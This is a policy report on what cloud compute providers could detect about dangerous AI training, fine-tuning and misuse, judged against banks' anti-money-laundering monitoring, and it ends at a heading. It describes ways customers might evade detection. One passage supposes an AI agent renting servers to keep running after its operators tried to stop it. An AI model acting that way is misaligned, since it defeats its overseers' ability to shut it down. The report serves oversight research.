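# What cloud compute providers could detect about dangerous AI activity, judged by banks' experience of monitoring customers

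## What compute providers record and how banks monitor customers

Compute providers are companies that rent out computing power. They include the large cloud businesses of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, smaller firms that specialise in renting out chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and the operators of data centres. Many organisations that build advanced AI systems depend on them, because few can afford to buy and house tens of thousands of specialised chips. Providers record what each customer rents and for how long, and often how the hardware behaves during that time.

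Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have asked whether providers could use those records to notice dangerous activity, such as a group secretly training a model that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. They usually take banking as their model. Under anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, banks must identify their customers, watch transactions for signs that someone is passing off criminal proceeds as lawful income, and report suspicions to the authorities. Banks have done this for decades, so their experience can be used to judge how well similar monitoring by compute providers might work.

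### Renting hardware for AI

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the calculations AI needs, mostly multiplications and additions on large grids of numbers. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A provider puts several accelerators in one server, or node, and connects many nodes through a fast network to form a cluster. Customers can take nodes on demand and pay by the second or the hour, or reserve them for days or months (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud*). The provider's management software usually runs underneath the customer's. A customer can also rent "bare metal", a machine on which it controls all the software. The provider then sees less of what happens inside the machine, but still controls the network.

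Providers usually know about very large orders in advance. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, note that purchases worth tens of millions of dollars normally go through a sales team, and that scarce chips force customers to ask ahead of time. Some developers are not ordinary renters. Microsoft built a supercomputer with more than 10,000 GPUs near Des Moines, Iowa, for OpenAI's exclusive use, and Google builds data centres for its own AI products. Heim and colleagues warn that when the provider and developer are partners or the same firm, both gain from fast progress and have a reason to collude on false reports.

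A workload is a job that a customer runs on rented hardware. The three types that matter most here are training, fine-tuning and inference. An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights by processing a huge body of data, often on thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model's weights using a smaller set of data. Inference runs the trained model, for instance to answer a user's question, without changing its weights.

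The size of a training run is the total number of operations, or single calculations on a chip, that it uses. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 accelerators for 30 days, about 2.6 million seconds, and each chip can perform at most 10^15 operations a second. The customer can then run at most 1,000 × 10^15 × 2.6 million, or 2.6 × 10^24, operations. Chips in real use never run at full speed throughout. If they average 40 per cent of their peak, the estimate drops to about 10^24. This kind of estimate, called compute accounting, requires little more than an invoice and the chip's data sheet. It gives only an upper limit for any one workload, since the customer may have used the whole amount on a single training run, on fifty small ones, or on inference. Telling those cases apart is a separate and harder task called workload classification.

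### Five tiers of data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six compute providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of large and small firms to find out what providers already know. They sorted the data into five tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Who collects it | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet address, device | Providers generally, to run accounts | Yes, much of it |
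| Billing records | Number and type of accelerators, hours of use | Providers generally, for invoices | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, network traffic between nodes | Many providers, to keep hardware healthy | Yes, by changing the workload, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node measurements | How busy an accelerator's cores and memory are | Some providers | Yes, at a similar cost |
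| Code and data | Programs, training data, settings | Normally only the customer has them | Unclear; depends on the method of checking |

Customer details are weak evidence because they come from the customer. Customers can easily give a false name or disguise their internet address, and Heim and colleagues mention a website that claimed to use AI to produce convincing photographs of fake identity documents. More thorough checks, such as commissioning an intelligence report on a company's owners, take staff and time. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, add that a provider would probably have to take the customer's word for facts such as a developer's safety testing or its history of security breaches.

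Billing records are much harder to falsify because the provider allocates the machines itself. A customer that understates the number of chips it needs gets fewer chips. But it can split an order across several accounts or providers, so that every invoice is accurate and none shows the whole job.

The two middle tiers are telemetry, measurements that the hardware reports about itself. A customer cannot directly enter a false power reading, but it can change the job that produces the reading, for example by leaving chips partly idle, using unusual number formats or sending needless traffic. This wastes computing time, and Heim and colleagues suggest that on a run costing tens of millions of dollars the waste might deter many customers, though this is a reasoned guess. Their overview lists cluster measurements as already collected, but in their appendix they say only that "some" providers record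 power draw and traffic. Providers would not usually collect finer readings for an individual customer, such as a count of operations at each level of numerical precision, and these would be hard to get on bare metal.

**Providers do not normally look at customers' code or data.** Their terms of service forbid it unless the customer agrees, the law compels it, or the provider must step in to keep its systems running. Customers with valuable models would be unlikely to accept less privacy. So a provider can know that 5,000 accelerators were heavily used for a month and still not know what data the resulting model was trained on or what people ask it. Confidential computing uses hardware to hide code and data even from the provider, but it could also let a customer prove a chosen fact, such as that it ran a particular safety test, without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues wrote that,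 as of early 2024, nobody had fully validated such proofs in commercial operation.

### One customer's path through a bank

Banks use a different kind of record. A hypothetical company, Marlow Tile, imports floor tiles and wants an account at a US bank.

The bank starts with the identity check, collecting and verifying the company's registered name, address and tax number. This duty, called know your customer (KYC), extends to beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. The US Treasury's definition, which Egan and Heim cite, covers anyone with substantial control or at least 25 per cent of the ownership.

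Next the bank asks what the account is for. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of US bank regulators, publishes the manual that bank examiners use. According to FFIEC's *Customer Due Diligence*, a bank should understand the purpose of the customer relationship, which can include the types of transaction to expect. Marlow Tile says it expects two transfers a month to a factory in Italy, card payments from shops and almost no cash. The bank uses these answers to build the customer risk profile that FFIEC calls for, and rates the company low-risk.

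A year later, Marlow Tile deposits 9,000 dollars in cash on each of six days within two weeks. None of the deposits triggers a currency transaction report (CTR), which US banks must file for every cash transaction above 10,000 dollars, suspicious or not. According to *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025) by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, a bank must add up the cash transactions it knows one person has made across all its branches, but only those within a single business day. Splitting transactions to stay below a reporting threshold is called structuring and is itself a crime under US law.

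Banks' software therefore contains rules for sums below the threshold. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* describes, for example, a filter for cash transactions between 7,000 and 10,000 dollars and another for deposits of around 3,000 dollars that add up to 30,000 within 15 days. Marlow Tile's deposits match a rule, so the software raises an alert. An inheritance or the sale of a house can also set off an alert, and the bank's 30-day deadline for reporting begins only when a review has found the activity suspicious.

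An analyst now compares the deposits with the expected pattern, searches the news and public registers, and may ask the company for an explanation. A clearance sale for cash would explain the deposits, but Marlow Tile produces no invoices, so the analyst recommends a report and passes the case to the manager or committee that decides. FFIEC calls this decision "inherently subjective", and its examiners mostly judge whether the bank has a sound procedure, not whether each decision was right. In its manual, FFIEC also tells banks to record their reasons when they decide not to report. Newer official guidance, posted by the credit union regulator NCUA (2025), encourages this but does not require it.

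The bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. The report is confidential and explains what the bank saw and why it looked wrong. The bank doesn't have to work out what crime, if any, lies behind the cash. It must report suspected laundering or structuring that involves at least $5,000. It must not tell Marlow Tile about the report, and the law protects it if the company sues over it.

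That is the job of the police and other investigators, who can consult the reports and decide whether to open a case. They may ask the bank to keep the account open so they can monitor it. Otherwise the bank decides for itself whether to keep the customer.

Some banks refuse or drop entire groups of customers, such as all small importers that handle cash, to avoid the cost and legal risk of monitoring them. Regulators do not formally ask for this practice, called de-risking. FFIEC's *Risks Associated with Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing* ties the depth of checks to the risk of the individual relationship and requires no extra steps for any particular type of customer.

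### How the idea reached the cloud

The US government ordered identity checks on foreign cloud customers in January 2021, aiming to stop hackers who rented American servers. Microsoft applied the idea to advanced AI in a white paper of May 2023, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*. The paper called for licences for the data centres that handle the most capable models and drew an explicit parallel with banks' know-your-customer duties. Operators would have to know who was using a model in certain sensitive cases, and one option was for them to report computing use "consistent with large training runs" to a regulator. Microsoft stood to benefit because it was well placed to obtain such a licence, although it also wrote that developers should have several licensed vendors to choose from.

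Egan and Heim worked out the parallel with banks in October 2023. In their scheme, a provider's duties start when a customer's use passes a threshold of total operations, initially set at around the amount used to train leading models of the time, such as GPT-4. The provider would then verify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners, and ask for a customer attestation, a formal statement of what the hardware is for. It would compare that statement with actual use, much as a bank compares deposits with the expected pattern. Customers approaching the threshold would trigger warnings at, for instance, 50 and 80 per cent of it. Egan and Heim acknowledged that a provider that cannot look at code and data will find a stated purpose hard to verify. They suggested starting with chip-hours, the type of cluster and the way its chips are connected, all of which the provider knows from the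 order.

Heim and colleagues widened the proposal in 2024 to four roles for compute providers:

- **Securing** means protecting models and data from theft, through locks and guards as well as network defences.
- **Record keeping** means storing selected information about customers and their use of hardware, so that investigators can trace an incident afterwards.
- **Verifying** is more active. The provider checks who a customer is and whether its workload fits what it declared.
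- **Enforcing** means limiting or cutting off access when a customer breaks the rules.

They rate some of these roles as much more feasible than others. Providers already keep records and can already shut an account. Providers could probably also verify a customer's identity and a large workload's type and number of operations. They probably couldn't verify anything about its code or data unless they looked inside the workload or confidential computing matured. Banks' alerts and analysts correspond to the verifying role, so the comparison with banks is most relevant to the part of the plan that providers have practised least.

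### Where the two industries differ

Compute providers' biggest advantage over banks is that they would have fewer customers to monitor. A bank has to monitor every shop and household that holds an account. Egan and Heim expected only a handful of models to reach their threshold in 2023, and they thought most customers would fall either far below it or well above it. There are also few suppliers. Allison and Triolo estimate that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of the world market for rented computing infrastructure in 2024. With so few cases, a provider could have people study each one. But the number is small only because the threshold is high. Egan and Heim accept that some smaller models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons, and that a threshold low enough to include all such models would produce too much information to be useful. They also expected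 more developers to reach the threshold as training runs grew.

Banks can see more of what their customers are doing than compute providers can. Neither industry usually sees the crime itself, such as the drug sale that produced the cash. But a bank does see the amount and date of a transfer, and usually who is on the other side. In structuring, where a customer splits up transactions to avoid reporting rules, the transactions themselves are the offence. A compute provider sees computing hours, power use and network traffic, which can look much the same whether a customer is training a model on medical images or on the genomes of viruses.

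The legal regimes also differ in age. Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act, the basis of the US system, in 1970 and extended it repeatedly, most heavily after the September 2001 attacks. Egan and Heim recount, however, that regulators did not enforce the reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and that few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reports and to more customers trying to evade them. Monitoring of AI computing has no such history, and in 2024 Heim and colleagues still described their own proposal as a conceptual model rather than a policy ready to put into practice.

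## Which dangerous activities leave a trace in the records

A very large training run is hard to hide from the cloud provider, because it takes tens of thousands of accelerators working together for weeks. Other activities that worry governments need far less hardware. Someone could strip the safeguards from a published model in an afternoon on a single server, and the invoice would look like thousands of others. A provider's ability to notice an activity depends on how much computing it needs and how many honest customers do something similar.

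### From an invoice to a number of operations

Compute accounting rests on one multiplication:

operations = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip actually reaches during the job. A good test case is the threshold in Executive Order 14110, the US order on AI that was in force from October 2023 to January 2025. It required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of that size would take about 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at a utilisation of 34 per cent. They don't state the chip speed behind this estimate. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use 989 trillion operations a second for the H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds, so the sum is:

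60,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.34 × (7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^26

That overshoots the threshold by more than half. Turning the formula round gives the number of chips that would just reach it:

10^26 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 38,000

The figure of 60,000 chips would be right if the peak speed were about 630 trillion operations a second, or if utilisation were about 22 per cent. Heim and colleagues may have had a slower version of the chip in mind, or left a margin. The gap matters less for their argument than for anyone using such a figure as an alert threshold, because a provider watching for orders of 60,000 chips would miss a competent developer who ordered 38,000.

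The other terms in the formula are uncertain too. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. An invoice for 60,000 chips over 90 days could therefore reflect a run of anywhere from 0.7 × 10^26 to 1.6 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the legal line. The speed of 989 trillion also applies only to calculations with 16-bit numbers. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers. At the 1,513 trillion that Denain and Wu use for 8-bit numbers, 25,000 chips would be enough to reach the line. A customer could also rent a third as many chips for 270 days.

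A provider can narrow the range by measuring how its machines are used. Heim and colleagues distinguish a theoretical compute budget, calculated from the machines on the invoice, from an empirical one, based on readings such as the number of instructions a chip has executed, the flow of data to its memory or its power draw. Power readings need careful calibration because power draw does not rise in proportion to computing speed. They also advise providers to record the rate of use, not just the total, because a customer that does only part of a run with one provider would still show a high rate there.

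However precise the total, it is only a ceiling for any single run. Denain and Wu show how far below the ceiling the largest run can lie. They compared what three AI companies spent on computing for research and development with the cost of the final training runs that produced their released models. The final runs took 9.6 per cent of the money at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at its competitor MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, on generating artificial training data and on models that the companies never released. MiniMax rents all its research computing from cloud services. If a single provider had supplied it and treated the whole bill as one training run, it would have overestimated the run by a factor of more than four. For OpenAI the factor would have been about ten. (These are shares of spending. Chips stand idle more often during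 experiments, so the final runs' share of actual operations was probably somewhat higher.)

Research accounts for only part of the computing such a customer rents. Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI hardware and models, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its computing in 2025 about evenly between research and inference.

### Training runs, large and small

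An undeclared training run above 10^26 operations would appear in billing records as tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for weeks or months. At Denain and Wu's assumed prices of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, 38,000 chips for 90 days would cost between about $120 million and $250 million. Heim and colleagues expect telemetry to show chips working at a fairly constant rate, regular traffic between machines and little contact with the internet. A public chat service's load would instead rise and fall with its users' day, and messages would continually pass in and out.

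Training also uses more energy than inference for the same amount of text. After running the text forward through the model, the chips must work backward through it to find out how to change each weight, which takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. Largely for this reason, classifiers can detect training well in the laboratory. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports 98.2 per cent accuracy using nine built-in readings. If a customer had attested that it was running a chat service, signs of training would give the provider a good reason to ask questions.

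Few customers do anything comparable. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first known model above 10^26 operations. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (10 in its low scenario, 80 in its high one). The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate. By the formula, that is equivalent to about 190,000 H100s running for 90 days. A provider would very probably notice if a little-known company placed an order on that scale.

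An established AI developer could hide a run much more easily, because it already rents so much computing. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's capacity in December 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. A run on 38,000 of them would occupy about 2 per cent, alongside many legitimate experiments that produce the same kind of power and traffic readings. A declared run, or several medium-sized runs side by side, could look like an undeclared one. There are also large users besides the famous developers. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers with the most hardware probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Detection is therefore likely when a run dominates a customer's account, but the evidence would be ambiguous if the customer were very large.

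Specialised models take less computing power to train. One trained on DNA or protein sequences, for example, might help to design medicines or to make a virus more dangerous. Epoch AI looked for publicly disclosed biology models trained with at least 10^25 operations and found none, though it listed 33 other models of that size. A run of 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the executive order's general threshold, would take about 500 H100s for a week at 34 per cent utilisation and cost roughly $125,000 to $250,000. By May 2025 at least 324 published models of all kinds had probably passed that size, so a provider would have no reason to single out a customer's order for such a run.

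Telemetry would probably show that a customer was training a model but not what kind of data the model was learning from, because the software converts both protein sequences and English sentences into numbers, and the chips do much the same arithmetic on both. An attestation helps only a little, because a customer with dangerous intentions could say it was building a protein model for drug research, just as an honest customer would. The provider might notice that a supposed drug company has no laboratory, staff or history, but it would have to check the customer to find this out, since billing and telemetry alone don't reveal a dangerous purpose.

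Fine-tuning that removes safeguards needs less still. Developers usually train a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making weapons. If they publish the weights, anyone can fine-tune the model on examples in which it complies. A rough estimate of the cost uses about six operations per weight for each token, the short piece of text that a model handles as a unit: two on the way forward and four on the way back. Suppose the model has 70 billion weights and the new examples contain 10 million tokens, or very roughly 7 million words. The job then takes:

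6 × (70 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^6) ≈ 4 × 10^18 operations

One server with eight H100s could finish the job in under half an hour at 34 per cent utilisation, at a cost of five to ten dollars. Jobs this small often run less efficiently, but even at 10 per cent utilisation the job would take about an hour and a half.

Providers cannot detect when a small fine-tuning job has a dangerous purpose, and better telemetry would not change that. Adapting a model to answer letters about insurance claims is the same process with different examples. Heim and colleagues are fairly confident about classifying large workloads but do not extend that judgement to small fine-tuning jobs. No provider would ask for a signed statement before a ten-dollar rental, and a dishonest customer would lose little by signing one. The work may not involve a provider at all. Epoch AI expects capabilities that appear at the frontier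 to become widely available in less than a year, partly through open models that run on a personal computer.

### Misusing finished models, and renting under a false name

Running a capable model for cyberattacks or fraud is inference. Criminals can choose among published models that are not far behind the best. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Inference takes only the forward pass, about two operations per weight for each token. Suppose a fraudster sends a million messages a day, each 1,000 tokens long, with a model that uses 40 billion weights for each token. That takes 8 × 10^19 operations a day, which fewer than ten H100s could perform even at 10 per cent utilisation, for a few hundred dollars a day.

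An AI model used for fraud or hacking would look to the provider like a small, steady inference job, as would a translation service or a shop's customer helpline. An attestation such as "automated customer messages" would be true of both a helpline and a fraud. Outgoing network traffic, which providers already meter, might reveal more. If a server contacts thousands of strangers' computers in an hour, its owner may be attacking them, or may be running a search engine or a licensed security test. Providers would therefore have only ambiguous evidence when misuse produces odd network traffic or complaints from victims, and could not detect it otherwise.

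Many criminals will use an AI company's chatbot instead of renting chips. The compute provider's customer is then the AI company, and the provider sees one person's fraud only as a tiny part of that company's inference load. The AI company is much more able to notice the fraud because it handles the conversations. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider inference hard to monitor because the monitor has to know about and watch every copy of the model. They suggest using strong security to keep the weights inside one data centre and monitoring that data centre closely. This could work for a closed model, but not for one that anyone can download.

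An AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out a task over many steps, might also rent hardware for itself, for example to keep a copy of the model running after its operators had tried to stop it. The copy would need enough memory for the model's weights, which one large server could provide. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each, has 1,128. If the agent kept using a model hosted elsewhere, it could rent an ordinary machine without accelerators, and the rental would not appear in any record of AI computing.

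Providers let customers start and stop machines through software, so rentals often happen without a person involved. Companies use scripts to add servers when demand rises, and some let agents do it. A dangerous rental differs from an innocent one in that no person authorised it, but neither billing records nor telemetry show whether anyone did. Account details are more useful, because somebody must have supplied a name, a payment method and perhaps an identity document. An attestation naming a responsible person would also give the provider someone to call. But if the agent is working through its operator's own account, all these details will be genuine. Whether a provider could detect the dangerous rental is therefore ambiguous when the account is opened, and afterwards it largely could not.

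With a stolen account, the provider can compare new activity with the owner's past use. A hospital may have rented two servers for years, always from the same city and during working hours. If its account suddenly orders 200 accelerators in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar device, several records change at once. Heim and colleagues note that providers already use such records to detect fraud. The victim will also see the invoice. The hospital itself could produce the same pattern by starting an AI project and hiring a contractor abroad, but a phone call to its known contact would usually settle the question. A thief who uses much more computing power than the owner did is likely to be detected, though perhaps only after the work is finished. A thief who takes a few spare hours a night could go unnoticed for longer.

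An account opened with false information has no earlier activity to compare new orders with, and no victim who would notice an unexpected bill. The customer invented the profile, so every order fits it. The customer's attestation is also part of the deception, so the provider has to check identity documents, payment details and company owners against outside sources. If the customer then pays on time and rents modest amounts, the provider has little reason to check again, so detection is ambiguous at best.

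| Activity | Hardware needed (illustrative) | What billing and telemetry show | What attestation adds | Innocent look-alike | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training above 10^26 operations | 38,000 H100s for 90 days | Huge order, steady load, regular traffic between machines | A statement that the telemetry can contradict | Declared run; several smaller runs | Likely for most customers; ambiguous inside a very large developer |
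| Small model trained on biological sequences | 500 H100s for a week | Medium-sized training job | A stated purpose that is hard to check | Drug research; any other training of that size | Out of reach without other evidence |
| Fine-tuning that removes safeguards | One server for an hour or two | Very small job, if it runs on rented hardware at all | Almost nothing | Ordinary adaptation of a model | Out of reach |
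| Inference for cyberattacks or fraud | About ten H100s | Steady inference; perhaps odd outgoing traffic | A vague statement that may be true | Helpline, translation service, security test | Ambiguous with odd traffic or complaints; otherwise out of reach |
| AI agent renting hardware | One large server, or no accelerators | Automated rental | A responsible person to contact | Scripts and authorised agents | Ambiguous at sign-up; mostly out of reach later |
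| Stolen account | Whatever the account allows | Break with the owner's past use | An earlier statement to compare with | New project, new staff, travel | Likely if use jumps |
| Falsely opened account | Whatever the account allows | Nothing unusual | Part of the deception | Any new customer | Ambiguous |

### Why the signals are getting weaker

The size of a customer's order is the best evidence a provider has, but more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. If the number of operations needed halved every year, a model that now takes 38,000 H100s for 90 days would take about 4,800 for the same period in three years. An order to train this equally dangerous model would then look like one from an ordinary mid-sized company.

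Recent models already show that a larger training run does not always produce a more capable system. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that observers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, despite the amount of data used to train it. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 itself used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, though it expected OpenAI to return to larger runs later. Inference is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Cheaper chips and stronger competition account for some of that fall, so it does not directly measure the drop in operations needed. But it also suggests that the number of accelerators used is a poor way to detect fraud.

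Meanwhile, the compute used for leading language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), and the largest known data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If it were all used for one job at 34 per cent utilisation, it would pass 10^26 operations in a little over two days. A fixed threshold therefore covers more and more routine commercial training, while capable models fall below it.

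Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from inference. A model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, so for much of a long run the power and memory readings can look like those of a busy chat service, interrupted by short periods of weight adjustment.

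This also makes it harder to estimate how much compute a run used. Denain and Wu assume lower utilisation for reinforcement learning because inference keeps chips less busy. Their main text gives a range of 5 to 20 per cent, and their appendix gives 1 to 10. For 38,000 H100s running for 90 days, that means anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 6 × 10^25 operations. A provider that assumed the usual 34 per cent would overestimate the run at 10^26 operations. If it counted only the hours that looked like training, it would miss most of the run.

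The change also weakens one of the more promising physical controls. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing chips into groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text but not the constant exchange of weight adjustments in ordinary large-scale training, so the groups would be usable for inference but nearly useless for a big training run. In reinforcement learning, though, the machines that produce attempts mostly send out text and need new weights only occasionally, so some of that work might fit within the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation.

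Heim and colleagues point out that providers would have to keep updating even a good classifier as models and training methods change, because the readings it depends on reflect current designs. Scher and Thiergart are more pessimistic. They consider it difficult to classify workloads from power draw and similar readings, at least when a well-resourced state is trying to cheat.

### Hiding a job and proving facts about it

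Confidential computing could remove part of the telemetry. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the rest of the machine cannot read, and data enters and leaves it encrypted. Customers want this protection against thieves and curious employees, but it also shields a dangerous job from the provider.

Encryption does not affect the billing records, because the provider still assigns the machines and knows when the rental starts and ends. The provider can also still measure power draw at the rack or the supply cable. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) distinguished training, inference and non-AI work on a single H200 with a probe that measured its power from outside. Encryption hides the contents of messages between machines, but the network needs a destination to deliver each message, so the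 provider can record its size, timing and destination. Links inside a server are harder to observe. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) report that the H100 already encrypts data passing between the chip and the rest of the computer when a single chip runs in confidential mode. They expect that jobs spread over several chips would also need encryption on the direct links between them.

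Readings from inside the chip are the least certain to remain available to the provider in confidential mode. A detailed count of instructions or memory accesses could reveal the secrets the customer is trying to protect, so a chip maker has good reason to block such counters in that mode. If the customer's protected software reads the sensors, the provider receives only what that software passes on. Which readings remain available depends on the chip and on how the provider sets it up. A provider that expects many confidential customers would do better to base its monitoring on invoices, external power meters and network switches. These are enough to detect many of the signs of a very large training run that Heim and colleagues list, but they are little help in telling small jobs apart.

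The same hardware could give providers better evidence than they have now, if customers cooperate. O'Gara and colleagues describe the basic procedure:

1. The chip creates a pair of matching digital keys. It keeps the private key and shares the public one with whoever will check the results.
2. While the job runs, a protected meter records a chosen fact, such as the number of clock cycles or the identity of the software loaded.
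3. A security module on the chip uses the private key to sign the record.
4. The checker uses the public key to confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody has altered it.

In principle, a customer could prove in this way how much computing a job used. Methods for proving which data a model was trained on are less advanced. Heim and colleagues cite one, but it requires the customer to show sensitive material to the checker. A biology company that wanted to prove it had left the genomes of dangerous viruses out of its training data would need a method without that requirement.

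The signature can be trusted only if the hardware is secure. Someone who extracts the private key can sign false records, and O'Gara and colleagues also list tampering with the meters as a possible attack. A customer can cheat more simply by leaving some jobs unreported. A compute provider is well placed to catch this because it knows how many chips the customer rented. It can add up the chip-hours in the signed records and subtract them from the chip-hours it billed. Scher and Thiergart describe the resulting argument that a customer cannot have carried out a forbidden run if too few unexplained chip-hours remain for one.

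A customer that rents 38,000 H100s for 90 days has about 82 million chip-hours. If it proves that 95 per cent of them went on permitted inference, the remaining 4.1 million allow at most about 5 × 10^24 operations at 34 per cent utilisation. That is far too few for a training run of 10^26 operations, but enough for fifty biology models of 10^23 operations each. To rule out even one of those models, the customer would have to account for 99.9 per cent of its chip-hours, and that proof would not cover any other account it holds.

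## What theory predicts about false alarms and over-reporting

A provider that searches thousands of jobs for something very rare will mostly flag innocent customers, even with a good detector. An economic model of bank reporting explains why the provider might also start to report customers it does not really suspect if the law punishes it for every case it misses.

### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

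A detector's recall is the share of guilty cases it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of innocent cases it flags. Analysts who review the flags care most about precision, the share of flagged cases that are guilty. Precision depends on recall, the false positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of all monitored cases that are guilty.

The classifier that Rahman and Tajdari built to recognise training from hardware readings had a recall of 98.9 per cent and a false positive rate of 3.06 per cent when nobody was disguising a job. Suppose a provider monitors 10,000 workloads that customers have declared to be something other than training, and 10 of them are hidden training runs. The classifier would then produce:

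- true flags: 10 × 0.989 ≈ 10
- false flags: 9,990 × 0.0306 ≈ 306
- precision: 10 ÷ (10 + 306) ≈ 3 per cent

Now suppose the provider monitors only 20 very large customers who say they are not training, and one of them is lying:

- true flags: 1 × 0.989 ≈ 1
- false flags: 19 × 0.0306 ≈ 0.6
- precision: 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.58) ≈ 63 per cent

Both results follow from Bayes' rule. A flag multiplies the odds of guilt by recall divided by the false positive rate, here 0.989 ÷ 0.0306, or about 32. Odds of 1 to 999 become 32 to 999, which is still a small chance, and odds of 1 to 19 become 32 to 19. The same classifier had a precision of 97.4 per cent in the laboratory, but more than half of the test runs there were training, so a provider looking for rare cases can't expect similar precision.

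To make half of its flags correct in the larger example, the provider would need a false positive rate of about 0.1 per cent with no loss of recall. Rahman and Tajdari note that the classifier's alarm threshold can be moved without retraining, and they expect a compute provider to set it high to spare legitimate customers. A high threshold would also let more hidden runs through. If a second test had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, only about 9 of the 306 innocent workloads would fail both. But the mistakes may well not be independent, because an inference job that resembles training in its power draw may also resemble it in its memory use.

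These sums apply the published rates to whole jobs, but Rahman and Tajdari calculated them from 30-second windows of readings. A 30-day job contains 86,400 such windows, so a provider that raised an alert for every suspicious window would flag practically all long jobs. To avoid this, it would have to wait until a large share of a job's windows looked like training. That would remove random errors, but the provider would still flag other kinds of jobs that look like training all the time.

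Training is usually lawful, so a flag from this classifier is also not enough to justify suspicion. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 customers occasionally retrain a model and forgot to tell the provider. A detector that made no errors would flag those 200 along with the 10 hidden runs, and fewer than 5 per cent of its flags would involve customers deliberately hiding their training. The provider would have to separate the two groups by other means, such as asking the customers.

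### Whether a small number of customers solves the problem

In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) accept many false alarms because they prefer unnecessary inspections to a missed training run. Their rule marks a workload as "potentially training" if it exceeds a limit on total operations, operations per second or the speed of the connections between machines. Someone would then inspect it. They assume that the inspections would not cost too much because fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and only a few companies can pay for it.

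This is convincing for the very largest orders. With 20 customers, the provider would expect less than one false alarm per round of checks. If cheating were ten times rarer, so that a round had a one in ten chance of including a liar, precision would fall to 14 per cent, but the number of false alarms would hardly change. Low precision is tolerable when the total is that small. Even so, an inspected customer may have to reveal commercial secrets and could take its business elsewhere.

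The argument gets weaker as the threshold falls. Seferis and Fist suggest screening workloads from 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the former US executive order, to catch runs that customers have split into pieces. They count the operations that the hardware could theoretically perform. About 390 H100 chips at full speed would reach this total in 30 days and rent for roughly $420,000 to $840,000. A company that runs a moderately busy chat service could rent that much without training anything, and exceeding this limit alone would be enough to flag it. If regulators lowered the thresholds to keep up with more efficient algorithms, which Seferis and Fist's figures put at about a factor of three each year, each reduction would bring in more ordinary customers.

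A classifier that detects training does not narrow the search for harmful fine-tuning or inference jobs. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs remove a model's safeguards. All 10,000 are training, so the classifier flags about 9,890 of them, and 0.1 per cent of the flagged jobs are harmful, the same as in a random sample. If 10 out of 10,000 inference jobs serve fraudsters, it flags about 3 per cent of jobs, whether harmful or not, and probably misses all ten harmful ones. Seferis and Fist treat the cheap removal of safeguards from published models as a case their method does not solve.

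### The "crying wolf" model

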